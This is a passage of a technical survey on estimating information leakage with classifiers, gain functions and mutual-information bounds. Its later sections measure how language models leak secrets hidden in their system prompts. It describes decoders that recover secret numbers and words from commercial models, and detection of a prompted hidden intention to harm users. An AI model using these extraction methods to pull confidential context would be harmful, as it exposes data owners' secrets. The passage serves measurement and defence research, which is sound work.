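### Choosing a method when the Bayes risk is unknown

In most of these experiments, the researchers judged whether a method had converged by comparing its error with the true R*. A real evaluator does not know R*, so they have to choose a method another way.

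In their paper, Cherubin and colleagues recommend choosing the method that converges fastest, but in their documentation they recommend the one with the smallest estimate. These rules can lead to different choices. On the system with 100,000 outputs, the lookup classifier's error stays above 0.97 for the first 3,000 samples, while k nearest neighbours come within 10% of the true value of 0.364. An evaluator who judged convergence by the flattest curve would choose the lookup classifier and miss most of the leak. Choosing the smallest estimate avoids this mistake.

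The price of choosing is small if there are enough held-out samples. Sterkenburg and Grünwald prove a bound that holds for every system. If an evaluator picks the best of m classifiers by their error on h held-out samples, the winner's true error exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

√(ln m / 2h)

on average. The same limit applies to how far the winner's measured error falls below its true error. For four methods and the 25,000 held-out samples of the location data, it is 0.5 percentage points. For the 250 held-out samples of a passport, it is 5.3 points, more than the whole distance between 0.462 and 0.5.

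The number of neighbours, k, can be chosen the same way. F-BLEAU's two logarithmic settings for k are too small for systems with wide noise. An evaluator with 25,000 held-out samples could try every k from 1 to 75,000, lose at most 1.5 points by selecting among them, and then measure the chosen k's error on fresh samples.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reconcile this guarantee with another of Wolpert's results. Wolpert showed that choosing the method with the *worst* held-out error wins on as many systems as choosing the one with the best, if one looks only at unseen outputs and weights all systems equally. Under that weighting, when there are few candidates and many samples, nearly all the candidates have an error close to 1/2, so it makes no difference which one the evaluator picks. Choosing the lowest held-out error still finds a candidate that is noticeably better than the others when there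 is one.

A good rule for choosing among methods does not help if all of them are poor. For example, after 1,000 samples from Spiky, the smallest error among F-BLEAU's methods is about 0.45, although R* is 0.

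## Neural networks, and guessers with other goals

Nearest-neighbour classifiers do badly on Spiky because the evaluator has to choose the distance measure in advance. A neural network adjusts its weights to the training samples, so it can learn which features of an output matter. Romanelli and colleagues used both kinds of classifier to estimate leakage in 2020. They also extended the estimates to guessers with goals other than guessing the whole secret in one try.

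### Gain functions

A gain function g(w, s) gives the value of guess w when the secret is s. The guess doesn't have to be a secret itself. The *g-vulnerability* is the expected gain of the best guesser who sees the output:

V_g = Σ_o max_w Σ_s π(s)P(o|s)g(w, s)

Three gain functions for a random two-digit number, with 100 possible values, show the range:

| Goal | Possible guesses | Gain | Best expected gain without an output |
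|---|---|---|---|
| Exact guess | 100 numbers | 1 if w is the secret | 0.01 |
| Two tries | 4,950 pairs of numbers | 1 if the pair contains the secret | 0.02 |
| Partial secret | 10 possible first digits | 1 if the secret starts with w | 0.10 |

With the first function, g-vulnerability is ordinary vulnerability. Leakage again compares the expected gain with and without the output, so it depends on the guesser's goal. An output that reveals only the last digit makes an exact guess ten times as likely to succeed, but it doesn't help someone who wants the first digit.

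Gains can also be graded. Someone trying to locate a person might assign a gain of 5 to guessing the right city block and 1 to guessing a neighbouring block.

### Copying samples in proportion to the gain

Ordinary classifiers are trained to guess correctly as often as possible, which is not the same as maximizing the guesser's gain. Romanelli and colleagues showed how to relabel the samples so that the two goals coincide, without estimating the channel's probabilities.

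Their first method, *data pre-processing*, works on samples that already exist. For each sample (s, o) and each guess w, it adds g(w, s) copies of the pair (w, o) to a new dataset. In the city example, the right block gets five copies and each neighbouring block gets one. The gains must be whole numbers, but an evaluator can first multiply fractional gains by a common factor. A classifier then learns to predict w from o.

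Let α be the average number of copies per sample, Σ_s Σ_w π(s)g(w, s), and let V′ be the ordinary vulnerability of w in the new data. The correctness theorem states that

V_g = α × V′

This holds because the pair (w, o) has probability Σ_s π(s)P(o|s)g(w, s)/α in the new data, and taking the largest of these over w for each output o, then summing over o, gives V_g/α.

Take the model that holds either 3 or 7 and tends to avoid saying its own digit. Suppose that correctly naming a 3 is worth 3 and correctly naming a 7 is worth 1. On average, 1,000 samples give these counts, with the number after copying in brackets:

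| Secret | Reply "3" | Reply "7" | Any other digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 (150) | 250 (750) | 200 (600) |
| 7 | 200 (200) | 100 (100) | 200 (200) |

There are now 2,000 pairs, so α is 2. The best classifier guesses 7 after the reply "3" and 3 otherwise, which is right for 200 + 750 + 600 = 1,550 pairs, or 77.5%. The g-vulnerability is therefore 2 × 0.775 = 1.55. Always guessing 3 gives an expected gain of 1.5, so the reply raises the expected gain by about 3%, compared with 30% when both digits are worth the same.

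The second method, *channel pre-processing*, is for evaluators who can query the system and know the prior. Instead of copying outputs, the evaluator changes how often each secret goes in:

1. Draw a guess w with probability Σ_s π(s)g(w, s)/β, where β is the sum of π(s)g(w, s) over all guesses and secrets.
2. Draw a secret s with probability proportional to π(s)g(w, s).
3. Run the system on s and record w with the output.

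The theorem has the same form, V_g = β × V″, where V″ is the vulnerability of w in these samples. In the example, β is 2, and the evaluator draws 3 with probability 0.75 and 7 with probability 0.25. The largest joint probabilities for the three kinds of reply are 0.1, 0.375 and 0.3, which again add up to 0.775. This method accepts fractional gains directly, and every sample comes from a new run of the system.

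Copying samples doesn't create new evidence. An evaluator who copies first and splits the data afterwards will put copies of the same sample in both the training and the held-out data, which makes the test too favourable, so the split has to come first. The held-out samples don't need copying, because the average gain of the classifier's guesses on them estimates the same quantity.

The factor α also magnifies errors. With ten secrets and two tries, there are 45 possible pairs and each secret belongs to nine of them, so α is 9. If the classifier's accuracy on the copied data is half a percentage point too low, the estimate of V_g is 4.5 points too low.

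### What the sample bounds can certify

Testing a trained classifier on held-out data works for average gains just as it does for success rates. The margin of error shrinks as 1/√n for n test examples, however many outputs the system has, and the classifier's true average gain is a lower bound on the best possible guesser's. The margin is also proportional to the range of the gains, so it is five times as wide for gains between 0 and 5 as for gains between 0 and 1.

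Romanelli and colleagues also bounded the loss from training on a finite sample, and this bound depends on how many classifiers the learning method can choose from. If there are H of them and the method picks the one with the highest training success, a standard version of the bound says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its true success rate is within

2√(ln(2H/δ)/(2n))

of the best in the class. H appears because the training results have to be accurate for all the candidates at once.

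A small network with 10,000 weights of 32 bits each can take up to 2^320,000 forms. With 50,000 training samples and 95% confidence, the bound allows a gap of 2.98 in the success rate, which is uninformative because no gap can exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 44 million samples, and the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the number of weights. In practice, networks often learn well from far fewer samples, but the bound can't be used to show that a particular network has done so.

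It also compares the classifier only with the best one in its class, which may be much worse than the ideal guesser. Suppose a network receives the output of system B as a single number and has one hidden layer of 1,000 rectified linear units, each of which returns zero on one side of a threshold and a straight line on the other. The score that decides between the two secrets then has at most 1,001 straight pieces, so the network's guess can switch at most 1,001 times across a million outputs, whereas the ideal guesser switches 999,999 times. The network's error cannot fall below 0.499, however many samples it has.

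If the evaluator feeds in the same number as binary digits, a single weight on the last digit is enough to reduce the error to 0. A network learns its own features, but the form of the input still affects which ones it can learn.

A network with a fixed architecture is not universally consistent, as k nearest neighbours is, because it cannot represent ever finer patterns as the data grow. Some networks are universally consistent, but the proofs require the number of units to grow with n at a suitable rate and the training to find the weights that make the fewest errors. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the weights in small steps and may stop far from the best weights.

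### Four systems with different output spaces

Romanelli and colleagues compared frequency counting with nearest neighbours and neural networks on four systems. The first system has ten secrets and 16,000 possible outputs. Each secret's outputs are scattered around its own centre, and the attacker has two guesses. The true g-vulnerability is 0.892.

That value is easy to check. The centres are 1,000 places apart and the typical noise is 500 places. The best pair of guesses is the two nearest centres, so for most secrets the attacker fails only if the noise exceeds 1,000 places, which happens with probability e^(−2), or 13.5%. For the two secrets at each end of the row, noise in one direction never causes a failure, so the attacker fails half as often. The average success rate is 0.892, compared with 0.67 for a single guess.

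With 10,000 training samples, coverage on this system would be about 61%. A typical output would have occurred only once, so the table would seldom list more than one secret for it. But as in the simulations with geometric noise, nearby outputs are nearly as informative as repeats, and both nearest neighbours and networks were more accurate than counting.

Another of the four systems, a medical histogram with added noise, has the same problem in several dimensions. If a histogram has five bars and the noise leaves 21 plausible heights for each, there are about 4.1 million possible outputs.

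The password checker, by contrast, has 2^128 secrets but only 128 outputs. Nobody could fill in a table with 2^128 rows, but a gain function can make that unnecessary. If the attacker already knows the first six bits of the password and wants the seventh, there are only two possible guesses. After relabelling, the table has 256 cells, and 10,000 samples put about 39 in each on average. Counting can be competitive on a system like this because nearly every output that matters has occurred many times.

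The remaining system hides a user's location, and the gain falls as the guess gets farther from the true place. As with the San Francisco data that Cherubin and colleagues used, how well counting works depends on how many places the privacy mechanism actually reports. It also depends on how many guesses the attacker distinguishes, but may not depend on the number of secrets at all.

### From a classifier to mutual information

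A classifier that approximates the ideal guesser can also be used to estimate mutual information. In *Information Leakage Detection through Approximate Bayes-optimal Prediction*, Gupta, Wever and Hüllermeier (2024) compared two ways of doing this, one using AutoGluon, a program that automatically tries many kinds of classifier and settings, and the other using TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained to classify small tables of data. They limited AutoGluon's search to methods they describe as consistent, but they capped the depth of its trees and the width of its networks, so consistency does not guarantee much here.

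Their *mid-point* estimator uses only the classifier's error, treating it as the Bayes risk, e. For two equally likely secrets, classical inequalities place the mutual information between 1 − h(e) and 1 − 2e bits, where h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. The estimator takes the middle of this range.

The range can be wide, such as 0.28 to 0.60 bits for an error of 0.2. A system that reports the secret but gets it wrong 20% of the time leaks 0.28 bits. A system that reveals the secret with certainty 60% of the time and otherwise reveals nothing has the same error but leaks 0.60 bits.

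Unequal priors cause a worse problem. If the secrets have probabilities 0.3 and 0.7 and nothing leaks, the error is 0.3 and the range runs from 0 to 0.28 bits, so the mid-point estimate is 0.14 bits instead of 0. In experiments by Gupta and colleagues, this estimator raised false alarms for every leak-free system in some imbalanced datasets.

The other estimator, *log-loss*, uses the probabilities a classifier assigns to the secrets. A classifier's log-loss is the average of −log₂ q, where q is the probability it gives the true secret. The ideal classifier's log-loss equals the entropy that remains once the output is known, so subtracting it from the prior entropy gives the mutual information. Any other classifier has a higher true log-loss, which makes the estimate too low on average if the prior is known and the samples are held out.

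However, the formula printed in the paper averages the entropy of the classifier's own predictions and never compares them with the true secrets, so it loses the one-sided guarantee. Suppose nothing leaks about two equally likely secrets, but a classifier always assigns 99% probability to one of them. The printed formula gives 0.92 bits of leakage. Using the ordinary log-loss instead gives −2.33 bits, and the negative value shows that the classifier is bad.

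The printed formula therefore relies on *calibration*, which adjusts the predicted probabilities so that, for example, predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Gupta and colleagues tested several calibration methods on simulated systems with 2 to 10 secrets and outputs of 2 to 20 numbers. For balanced, noise-free systems, TabPFN calibrated with isotonic regression had an average error of about 0.3% of the secret's entropy. When the researchers replaced half the secrets with random ones, the error rose to 21%, compared with about 7% for two other calibration methods. An evaluator who does not know how noisy the system is cannot tell from these results which method to use.

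### Testing many models at once

To test whether a system leaks at all, Gupta and colleagues took the ten best models from the search and computed ten estimates of mutual information for each by cross-validation, holding out a different tenth of the data each time. They then ran a t-test on each model's ten estimates to get a p-value for the hypothesis that the true mutual information is zero.

Testing ten models instead of one makes a false alarm more likely. The researchers corrected for this with the Holm-Bonferroni method at a significance level of 0.01. The method compares the smallest p-value with 0.01/10, the next with 0.01/9, and so on, and stops at the first that is too large. They reported a leak only if at least five models' results were significant after the correction.

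The correction limits false alarms only if each p-value is valid. If the estimates are biased upward, all ten can be slightly above zero and close together, and the t-test will give a very small p-value even though there is no leak. Requiring five models to agree does not help if they share the bias. With AutoGluon, two of the calibration methods made the estimates overfit and produced false alarms for every leak-free system in some datasets. Comparing the estimates with those from shuffled data, as in the passport study by Chothia and Guha, would reveal such a bias.

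The main practical test was on a web server that used OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. In an attack that Daniel Bleichenbacher published in 1998, someone sends a server many altered messages and learns from its reactions which ones decrypt to a correctly formatted text. The secret was whether a message was correctly formatted, and the output was a list of 124 to 154 measurements of the network traffic. Each test set covered ten kinds of incorrect formatting, with about 900 to 4,100 messages for each kind. Five kinds made the server take longer and five did not, so random verdicts would be right half the time.

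| Method, on balanced data | Correct verdicts, delays up to 25 µs | Correct verdicts, delays of 25 µs or more |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, calibrated log-loss | 67% | 99% |
| AutoGluon, t-test on accuracy | 61% | 99% |
| Earlier estimators of mutual information | about 50% | about 50% |

For long delays, testing whether the classifier beat blind guessing worked as well as converting its predictions into mutual information. For short delays, the conversion may have helped a little, but a third of the verdicts were still wrong. When only a tenth of the messages were incorrectly formatted, calibrated TabPFN was right 69% of the time for short delays. A run took about 40 minutes with AutoGluon and eight and a half hours with TabPFN.

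### A limit on guaranteed mutual information

Even a perfect search over classifiers cannot certify a large amount of mutual information from a small sample unless the evaluator knows something about the distribution. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, considered any method whose result is a valid lower bound with 99% confidence for every possible distribution. They proved that, with N ≥ 50 samples from any system, the result is at most

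2 ln N + 5

nats with a probability of at least 0.96. This is 27 bits for 1,000 samples and 34 bits for 10,000.

The proof uses the fact that mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the secret, so a lower bound on mutual information is also a lower bound on entropy. N samples from a set of many times N² equally likely values will probably all be different, just as they would be if the set were infinite. The samples therefore don't distinguish the two cases, and a method that reported much more than the logarithm of N² would be wrong for the finite set.

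The limit for a related quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is ln N. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) concludes from this that the number of samples needed for a guaranteed lower bound on mutual information grows exponentially with the mutual information.

The limit makes no difference for a two-digit number, which can leak at most 6.6 bits. For a 128-bit password, certifying a complete leak in this way would take at least about 10^18 samples. The theorem also contradicts a published claim about MINE, a neural network estimator that Gupta and colleagues used as one of their baselines. MINE's inventors claimed that the number of samples it needs grows only polynomially, but McAllester and Stratos traced this claim to a misapplied inequality.

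They proposed giving up the guarantee and estimating two entropies separately, one for the secret alone and one for the secret given the output. Each estimate comes from fitting a probability model and measuring its log-loss. Both tend to be too high, so their difference can be too high or too low. On simulated data with 106 nats of mutual information, this method gave 104 and MINE gave 35, even though they had tuned every method using the correct answer. On pairs of related news articles, it gave 120 bits. On shuffled pairs, which share no information, it gave −2.4 bits.

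A leakage evaluator often draws the secrets and so knows their entropy exactly, an advantage the theorem does not account for. The evaluator then has to estimate only the log-loss from samples, and the sampling error shrinks as 1/√N. Suppose a program prints a random 128-bit password, and a guesser puts half its probability on the printed value and spreads the rest evenly over all passwords. The guesser's log-loss is 1 bit and cannot exceed 129 bits on any sample. With 10,000 held-out samples, the 99% margin of error is about 2 bits, so the evaluator can certify about 125 bits of leakage, compared with at most 34 when the distribution of secrets is unknown.

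## What changes when the output is text

A location mechanism has one table of probabilities, but a language model has a different table for every combination of prompt, context and sampling settings. The evaluator has to fix all three before the leakage is well defined and can be estimated.

### The channel of a language model

Fairoze and colleagues treat a language model as a function that turns a prompt p and a context c into a probability distribution over replies, written here as M(r|p,c). The context holds the secret and everything else the model has been given, such as instructions and the user's other data. If the observer sees k replies to the same prompt in the same context, the channel is

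P(r₁, …, r_k | s) = Σ_c P(c|s) × M(r₁|p,c) × … × M(r_k|p,c)

The sum runs over every context that can occur with the secret s.

The model that holds 3 or 7 and tends to avoid naming its own digit shows how much the settings matter. Suppose it names the eight digits other than 3 and 7 equally often. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1.

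| Temperature | Replies seen | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.725 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.91 |

At temperature 0 the model always answers 7 when its secret is 3, and 3 when its secret is 7, so a single reply reveals the secret. A low temperature can also remove a leak. If the most likely reply is the same for every secret, the model always gives that reply at temperature 0 and reveals nothing.

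The prompt matters just as much. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal it and asked them to write something. When asked for a short joke, Claude Opus 4.6 told the same one for 11 of the 15 secret words, and a second copy of the model matched words to jokes no better than chance. When asked for a story, it leaked enough that the second copy, given a secret word and two stories, picked the right story 78% of the time. For DeepSeek V3.2, moving the word from the system prompt to the user's message raised the rate of correct matches from 78% to 94%.

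The rest of the context also affects how much the outputs reveal. Fairoze and colleagues recovered a two-digit number from GPT-5.4 in 49% of cases when a short context introduced it as a secret code, but in only 1%, the chance rate, when it was one line of a cluttered memory file.

The analyst also has to choose the guesser's goal. With up to 20 guesses, the reader named the exact word behind 14 of 30 Opus stories. This result and the 78% figure are based on different gain functions, so one can't be substituted for the other.

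### Three kinds of secret

When the secret is a value in the context, the evaluator writes the context and so can set the secret to any value and sample the model's outputs as often as the budget allows.

Whether a text was in the training data is harder to study, because sampling this channel properly would mean training many models with the text and many without it. Evaluators usually have one model and many texts, so they treat each text as one sample. The result is an average over texts that depends on how the texts were chosen.

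Counting can still help with text because a single next word often repeats across samples, even though a whole reply almost never does. In *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) sample the model's output repeatedly to estimate the probability of each word of the text, smooth the observed frequencies, and combine the results into an estimated likelihood for the whole text. They use this likelihood as evidence of membership, since a model tends to give higher probability to text it was trained on. They also compute it after different prefixes, which widens the gap between members and non-members.

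The secret can also be the identity of the model. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) sent the same prompts to five chat models and trained a classifier on 10,000 replies from each. The classifier identified the right model for 97.1% of held-out replies, against 20% for blind guessing. Here each row of the channel is a model, and the prompts vary. The classifier received only the replies, and an observer who also knew the prompts could do at least as well.

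*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) addresses a related question: whether a company that offers access to an open model runs the original or a cheaper, altered version.

### Why text has no useful counts and no obvious distance

Long replies seldom repeat, so counting them gives little information. However, a model uses only a tiny fraction of the 10^470 possible 100-token replies, so that number overstates the problem.

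Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure the effective number of replies as e^H, where H is the entropy of the reply in nats. This is how many equally likely replies would be just as unpredictable. For a reply of N tokens, it equals B^N, where B is the *branching factor*, the average number of plausible next tokens. They found that alignment training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, typically divides B by two to five, and can cut it from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a reply. If B were 2 throughout, 100 tokens would give about 10^30 effective replies, and even if it were 1.2, they would give about 83 million, which is still too many to estimate with frequency counts.

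Nearest-neighbour methods require a distance between texts. Gao and colleagues got the best results with one based on Hamming distance, which counts the positions where two replies have different tokens. With an average of ten replies per prompt, their test detected compressed or watermarked versions of a model with a median probability of 77%. Its performance also suffered less than that of counting as replies grew from 1 to 50 tokens.

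This distance also has two weaknesses. Adding one word at the start of a reply shifts all the others, so two almost identical texts can look completely different. The test also compares only how often each token occurs at each position. Suppose a model writes "left, left" or "right, right" with equal probability under one secret, and "left, right" or "right, left" with equal probability under the other. Each word is equally common at each position under both secrets, so the test detects no difference, although every reply reveals the secret.

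Evaluators therefore usually replace the text with something easier to compare:

- **Digit frequencies.** The evaluator counts how often each digit appears. This catches a model that avoids or repeats its secret number.
- **Length and style.** A short list of measurements, such as word count and punctuation, describes each reply.
- **Sentence embeddings.** A neural network turns the text into a fixed-length list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Nearest neighbours with Euclidean distance then work as they do for any other list of numbers, but their error converges to the Bayes risk of the embedding, not of the text.
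- **A fine-tuned language model.** The evaluator trains a small model to read the whole reply and predict the secret. Fairoze and colleagues added the words "My secret number is" to each reply and trained the model only on the digits that followed, so it could learn for itself which features mattered.

No choice of features is best for every model. When Fairoze and colleagues hid a single digit, digit frequencies revealed it far more often than embeddings did for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but far less often for Claude Opus 4.6.

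### Why every summary gives a lower bound

Let f be any rule that turns an output o into a summary t. A guesser who sees only the summary must make the same guess for every output that shares it. The vulnerability given the summary is therefore

Σ_t max_s Σ_{o: f(o)=t} π(s)P(o|s) ≤ Σ_t Σ_{o: f(o)=t} max_s π(s)P(o|s) = V

where V is the vulnerability given the full output. The inequality holds because choosing one secret for a whole group of outputs cannot beat choosing the best secret for each output separately. The two sides are equal only if, in every group, one secret is a best guess for all the outputs.

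The same proof works for a random transformation, such as a paraphrase by another language model, as long as the transformation has no other access to the secret. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues state that, for any prior, processing an output further cannot lower the Bayes risk. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Information-Flow Control via Protocol Composition* (2018) extends this result to other measures of vulnerability. When vulnerability after an output is an average over the guesser's possible beliefs, further processing never increases it if and only if the measure is a convex function of those beliefs.

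Sun and colleagues trained classifiers on several altered versions of the replies from the five chat models:

| What the classifier saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full text | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only | 73.1% |
| A one-paragraph summary by another model | 58.1% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |

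Apart from sampling error, each figure is a lower bound on the vulnerability of the full text. An evaluator who tried only shuffled letters would have reported 39.1% and missed most of the leak.

The theorem applies to the best possible guesser, though, and not necessarily to trained classifiers. An older neural network, ELMo, reached only 90.8% on the full text, while the newer one used for the table reached 95.1% without punctuation or formatting. Discarding information can only lower the best possible accuracy, but it can raise the measured bound if it makes the pattern easier to learn.

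A verdict from another language model is also a summary. When Holtzman and West had Claude Opus 4.6 read DeepSeek's stories, it matched 87% of the words correctly, while DeepSeek matched 78% when it read its own. Both figures are lower bounds on how much the same stories reveal, so the higher one is more informative.

A reader that does worse than chance also reveals a leak. When GPT-5.4 was told to avoid anything associated with the secret word, it wrote stories so unrelated to the word that the reader picked the right story only 8.8% of the time. Reversing every answer would make the reader right 91.2% of the time. To claim that figure, an evaluator should use one set of stories to decide whether to reverse the answers and another to measure the success rate.

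### Adding up evidence from several replies

Suppose the secret is either a or b and the replies are independent once the secret is known. Their probabilities then multiply, so the logarithms add up:

log [P(a|r₁,…,r_k) / P(b|r₁,…,r_k)] = log [π(a)/π(b)] + Σ_i log [P(r_i|a) / P(r_i|b)]

Each term in the sum is a *log-likelihood ratio*. In the example with 3 and 7, the reply "7" adds 0.92 in favour of 3, the reply "3" subtracts 1.39, and any other digit adds nothing. After the replies 7, 7, 3, 5 and 7, the total is 1.36, which makes 3 about 3.9 times as likely as 7 and gives 3 a probability of 0.80.

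Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, used this method on signals that are very weak in a single reply. He told an open-weight assistant, Olmo 3 7B Instruct, that it loved either owls or trains, and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. He then scored each sequence with the base model, the version of Olmo before it became an assistant, under two headers that described an owl-loving and a train-loving assistant. The AUC, which is the probability that replies from one source get a higher score than replies from the other, was 0.62 for one sequence and 0.96 when he summed the scores of 30.

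An AUC puts a lower bound on the best guesser's success rate, though it is not itself a success rate. At any threshold on the score, the rate of correct detections exceeds the rate of false alarms by at most the total variation distance, TV, so AUC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2. An AUC of 0.96 therefore requires a TV of at least 0.72, and the best guesser between two equally likely sources succeeds at least 86% of the time.

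### Replies that share an unknown context

The sum is correct only if the secret is the only unknown the replies share. Suppose a user has a 50% chance of having an illness, and the context also includes whether the user gardens. Of users with the illness, 60% garden, compared with 40% of the others. The model mentions gardening in every reply if the user gardens and never otherwise.

One reply that mentions gardening raises the probability of the illness to 0.6. Nine more such replies add no information, because they repeat what the first one revealed. Treating all ten as independent multiplies the odds by 1.5 ten times and gives a probability of 0.98. An evaluator who used this figure would report a vulnerability near 1, when the true value is 0.6 for any number of replies.

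The mistake can also hide a leak. Suppose that under secret a the model uses the same spelling in every reply, either British or American with equal probability, depending on the rest of the context. Under secret b it picks a spelling at random for each reply. A single reply reveals nothing, so each reply's log-likelihood ratio is 0 and so is their sum. But two replies with different spellings prove that the secret is b. The true vulnerability is 0.75 with two replies and 0.999 with ten.

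This affects the algorithm that Fairoze and colleagues call the optimal adversary. It estimates each reply's probability, averaged over contexts, and multiplies the k probabilities, even though a single context produced all k replies. The product is exact if the secret is the only part of the context that varies. If the guess concerns one digit of a longer number, the replies also depend on the same other digits, so the product is an approximation.

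The correct calculation multiplies the probabilities within each possible context and then averages over contexts, as in the formula for the channel. Another solution is to train a classifier on the whole set of replies as a single output. A success rate measured on new contexts is a valid lower bound even if the guesser multiplied wrongly, because it depends only on how many guesses are correct. But the ten replies from one context then count as a single test.

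### Exact scoring with an open-weight model

If anyone can download and run the model, and there are only a few candidate secrets, the evaluator doesn't need a classifier. A language model generates a reply token by token, so the log-probability of the reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The evaluator can compute this sum for any reply under any secret:

1. Draw a secret from the prior, put it in the context and sample a reply.
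2. Put each candidate secret in the context in turn and compute the log-probability of that same reply.
3. Use Bayes' rule to turn these numbers into a probability for each secret.
4. Record the largest of these probabilities, and average it over many replies.

Suppose two secrets, a and b, are equally likely, and a reply has a log-probability (in natural logarithms) of −120.0 under a and −121.1 under b. The reply's probability under a is about 8 × 10^−53, so it will almost certainly never occur again, but guessing the secret requires only the difference of 1.1 between the two log-probabilities. The reply is e^1.1, or about 3.0, times as likely under a as under b, so the best guess is a, which has a probability of 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75 of being correct.

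The average of the largest probability is an unbiased estimate of vulnerability, because

Σ_o P(o) max_s P(s|o) = Σ_o max_s π(s)P(o|s) = V

With two secrets, each recorded value lies between 0.5 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a 95% margin of ±2.1 percentage points for 1,000 replies, whether the model has ten possible replies or 10^470. Unlike a classifier's success rate, the estimate can also set an upper limit on leakage. The number of scorings grows with the number of possible secrets. For 1,000 replies, it is 100,000 with 100 possible secrets and 10 million when the secret is a four-digit number.

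The probabilities have to come from the model that wrote the replies. *SNEAK* (Avsian and Heck, 2026) instead uses separate models to judge hints about a secret word from a list of 10 to 12. Its leakage score is the probability a judge gives to the true word, rescaled so that chance is 0 and certainty is 1, with negative values set to 0. This measures the judges' estimates, which can differ from what the hint reveals. Setting negative values to 0 also raises the average score of hints that reveal nothing. Random, unrelated words scored 7.9 out of 100, but would have averaged about 0 without this step.

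Amram similarly found that the base model's log-likelihood ratios overstated the evidence. An evaluator who uses a substitute model should therefore test the model's guesses against known secrets, which again gives a lower bound.

### What can make the scores wrong

*Truncated sampling.* Many systems drop unlikely tokens and rescale the remaining probabilities before sampling, so the scores must include both steps. A common rule keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. Suppose the model chooses between two words with probabilities 0.88 and 0.12 under secret a, and 0.92 and 0.08 under secret b. The rule keeps both words under a but only the likelier one under b, so anyone who sees the rarer word knows the secret is a. Vulnerability rises from 0.52 to 0.56, and scores that ignored the truncation would miss the increase.

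Amram filtered out written answers that mentioned animals and similar topics, which removed 48% of the owl-loving model's answers and 2% of those from the model with no special prompt. Each remaining answer is therefore stronger evidence for the owl prompt than its score suggests, by about ln(0.98/0.52), or 0.63. Over 30 answers, this adds up to 19. If the shift is the same for every question, it doesn't affect the AUC, but it would badly distort probabilities calculated with Bayes' rule.

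Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, but the user sees only the answer. The probability of that answer is a sum over every possible line of reasoning, which nobody can compute. Scoring the reasoning and the answer together instead gives the vulnerability for someone who reads both. This is an upper limit on what the user learns, because the user sees only part of that text.

Scoring each reply with the rest of the real context in place gives an upper limit on what the reply reveals, because it assumes an observer who knows everything except the secret. To estimate what a reply reveals to an observer who doesn't know the rest of the context, an evaluator has to average the reply's probability over many possible contexts. When replies are long, a few contexts can dominate that average, so a stable estimate may need a great many contexts.

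Within these limits, an evaluator can use exact scoring to test the black-box methods. The evaluator generates replies with an open-weight model, computes the true vulnerability and checks how much of it a classifier finds. Cherubin and colleagues did this kind of check with simulated channels.

Amram's experiments come close to this. He scored the replies with the model that wrote them and its real system prompts, and treated the result as the ceiling for any method. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test between two fixed hypotheses detects more at the same false-alarm rate. With six possible system prompts, including one that told the model it secretly wanted to harm the user, exact scoring identified every hidden intention from ten answers. The base model with written descriptions was right 50% of the time. GPT-4.1 and Olmo itself, asked which prompt had produced the answers, did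 no better than chance (17%). They had no training examples, so the comparison does not show how close a trained decoder would come to the ceiling.

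## Experiments on language models

Exact scoring requires a model's weights, which most leading companies do not release. An evaluator of a commercial model has only its replies, so they must rely on frequency counts or on a *decoder*, a classifier that predicts the secret from the replies.

### A secret number and ordinary requests

In April 2026, Fairoze and colleagues ran their test on eight commercial models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. For each model and secret length, they placed 1,000 random numbers in the system prompt, one at a time, and collected ten replies to each of 18 requests. Six requests asked for lists or tables of numbers as long as the secret, five for random digits or numbers, and five for texts such as a recipe or a quiz. The other two came in the second turn of a conversation.

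The *frequency-based Bayesian decoder* counts digits rather than whole replies, which hardly ever repeat. For each request and each position in the secret, it learns how often each digit from 0 to 9 appears in the replies. It then uses Bayes' rule to turn the digit counts of new replies into a probability for each possible digit of the secret, multiplying the evidence from different requests.

Counts can reveal a secret number that a model never outputs. Suppose a model picks numbers uniformly from 00 to 99 but always avoids its secret. After 200 picks, about 13 other numbers are also missing by chance, which leaves about 14 candidates. After 1,000 picks, the secret is almost certainly the only number missing.

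Fairoze and colleagues found that the real models avoided their secrets, writing them less often than a uniform choice would. The models that avoided their secrets most also tended to leak most (rank correlation 0.95), but this mainly reflects the gap between models that leak a lot and models that leak little. GPT-5.4 avoided its secret number slightly more than Claude Opus 4.6 did, but leaked less.

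The other decoders are small open language models, fine-tuned to predict the secret's digits from a reply. One version predicts every digit directly. Another predicts them from left to right, using the digits already guessed, and a third combines the two methods. An adaptive version also changes the requests to ask for random numbers that begin with the digits guessed so far.

| Digits in the secret | Chance of guessing the whole number | Best results |
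|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100% for six models, 99% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 37% for GPT-5.4 nano |
| 2 | 1% | 100% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| 4 | 0.01% | 82% for Claude Opus 4.6, 44% for Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| 8 | 0.000001% | 41% of individual digits for Gemini 3.1 Pro (chance is 10%) |

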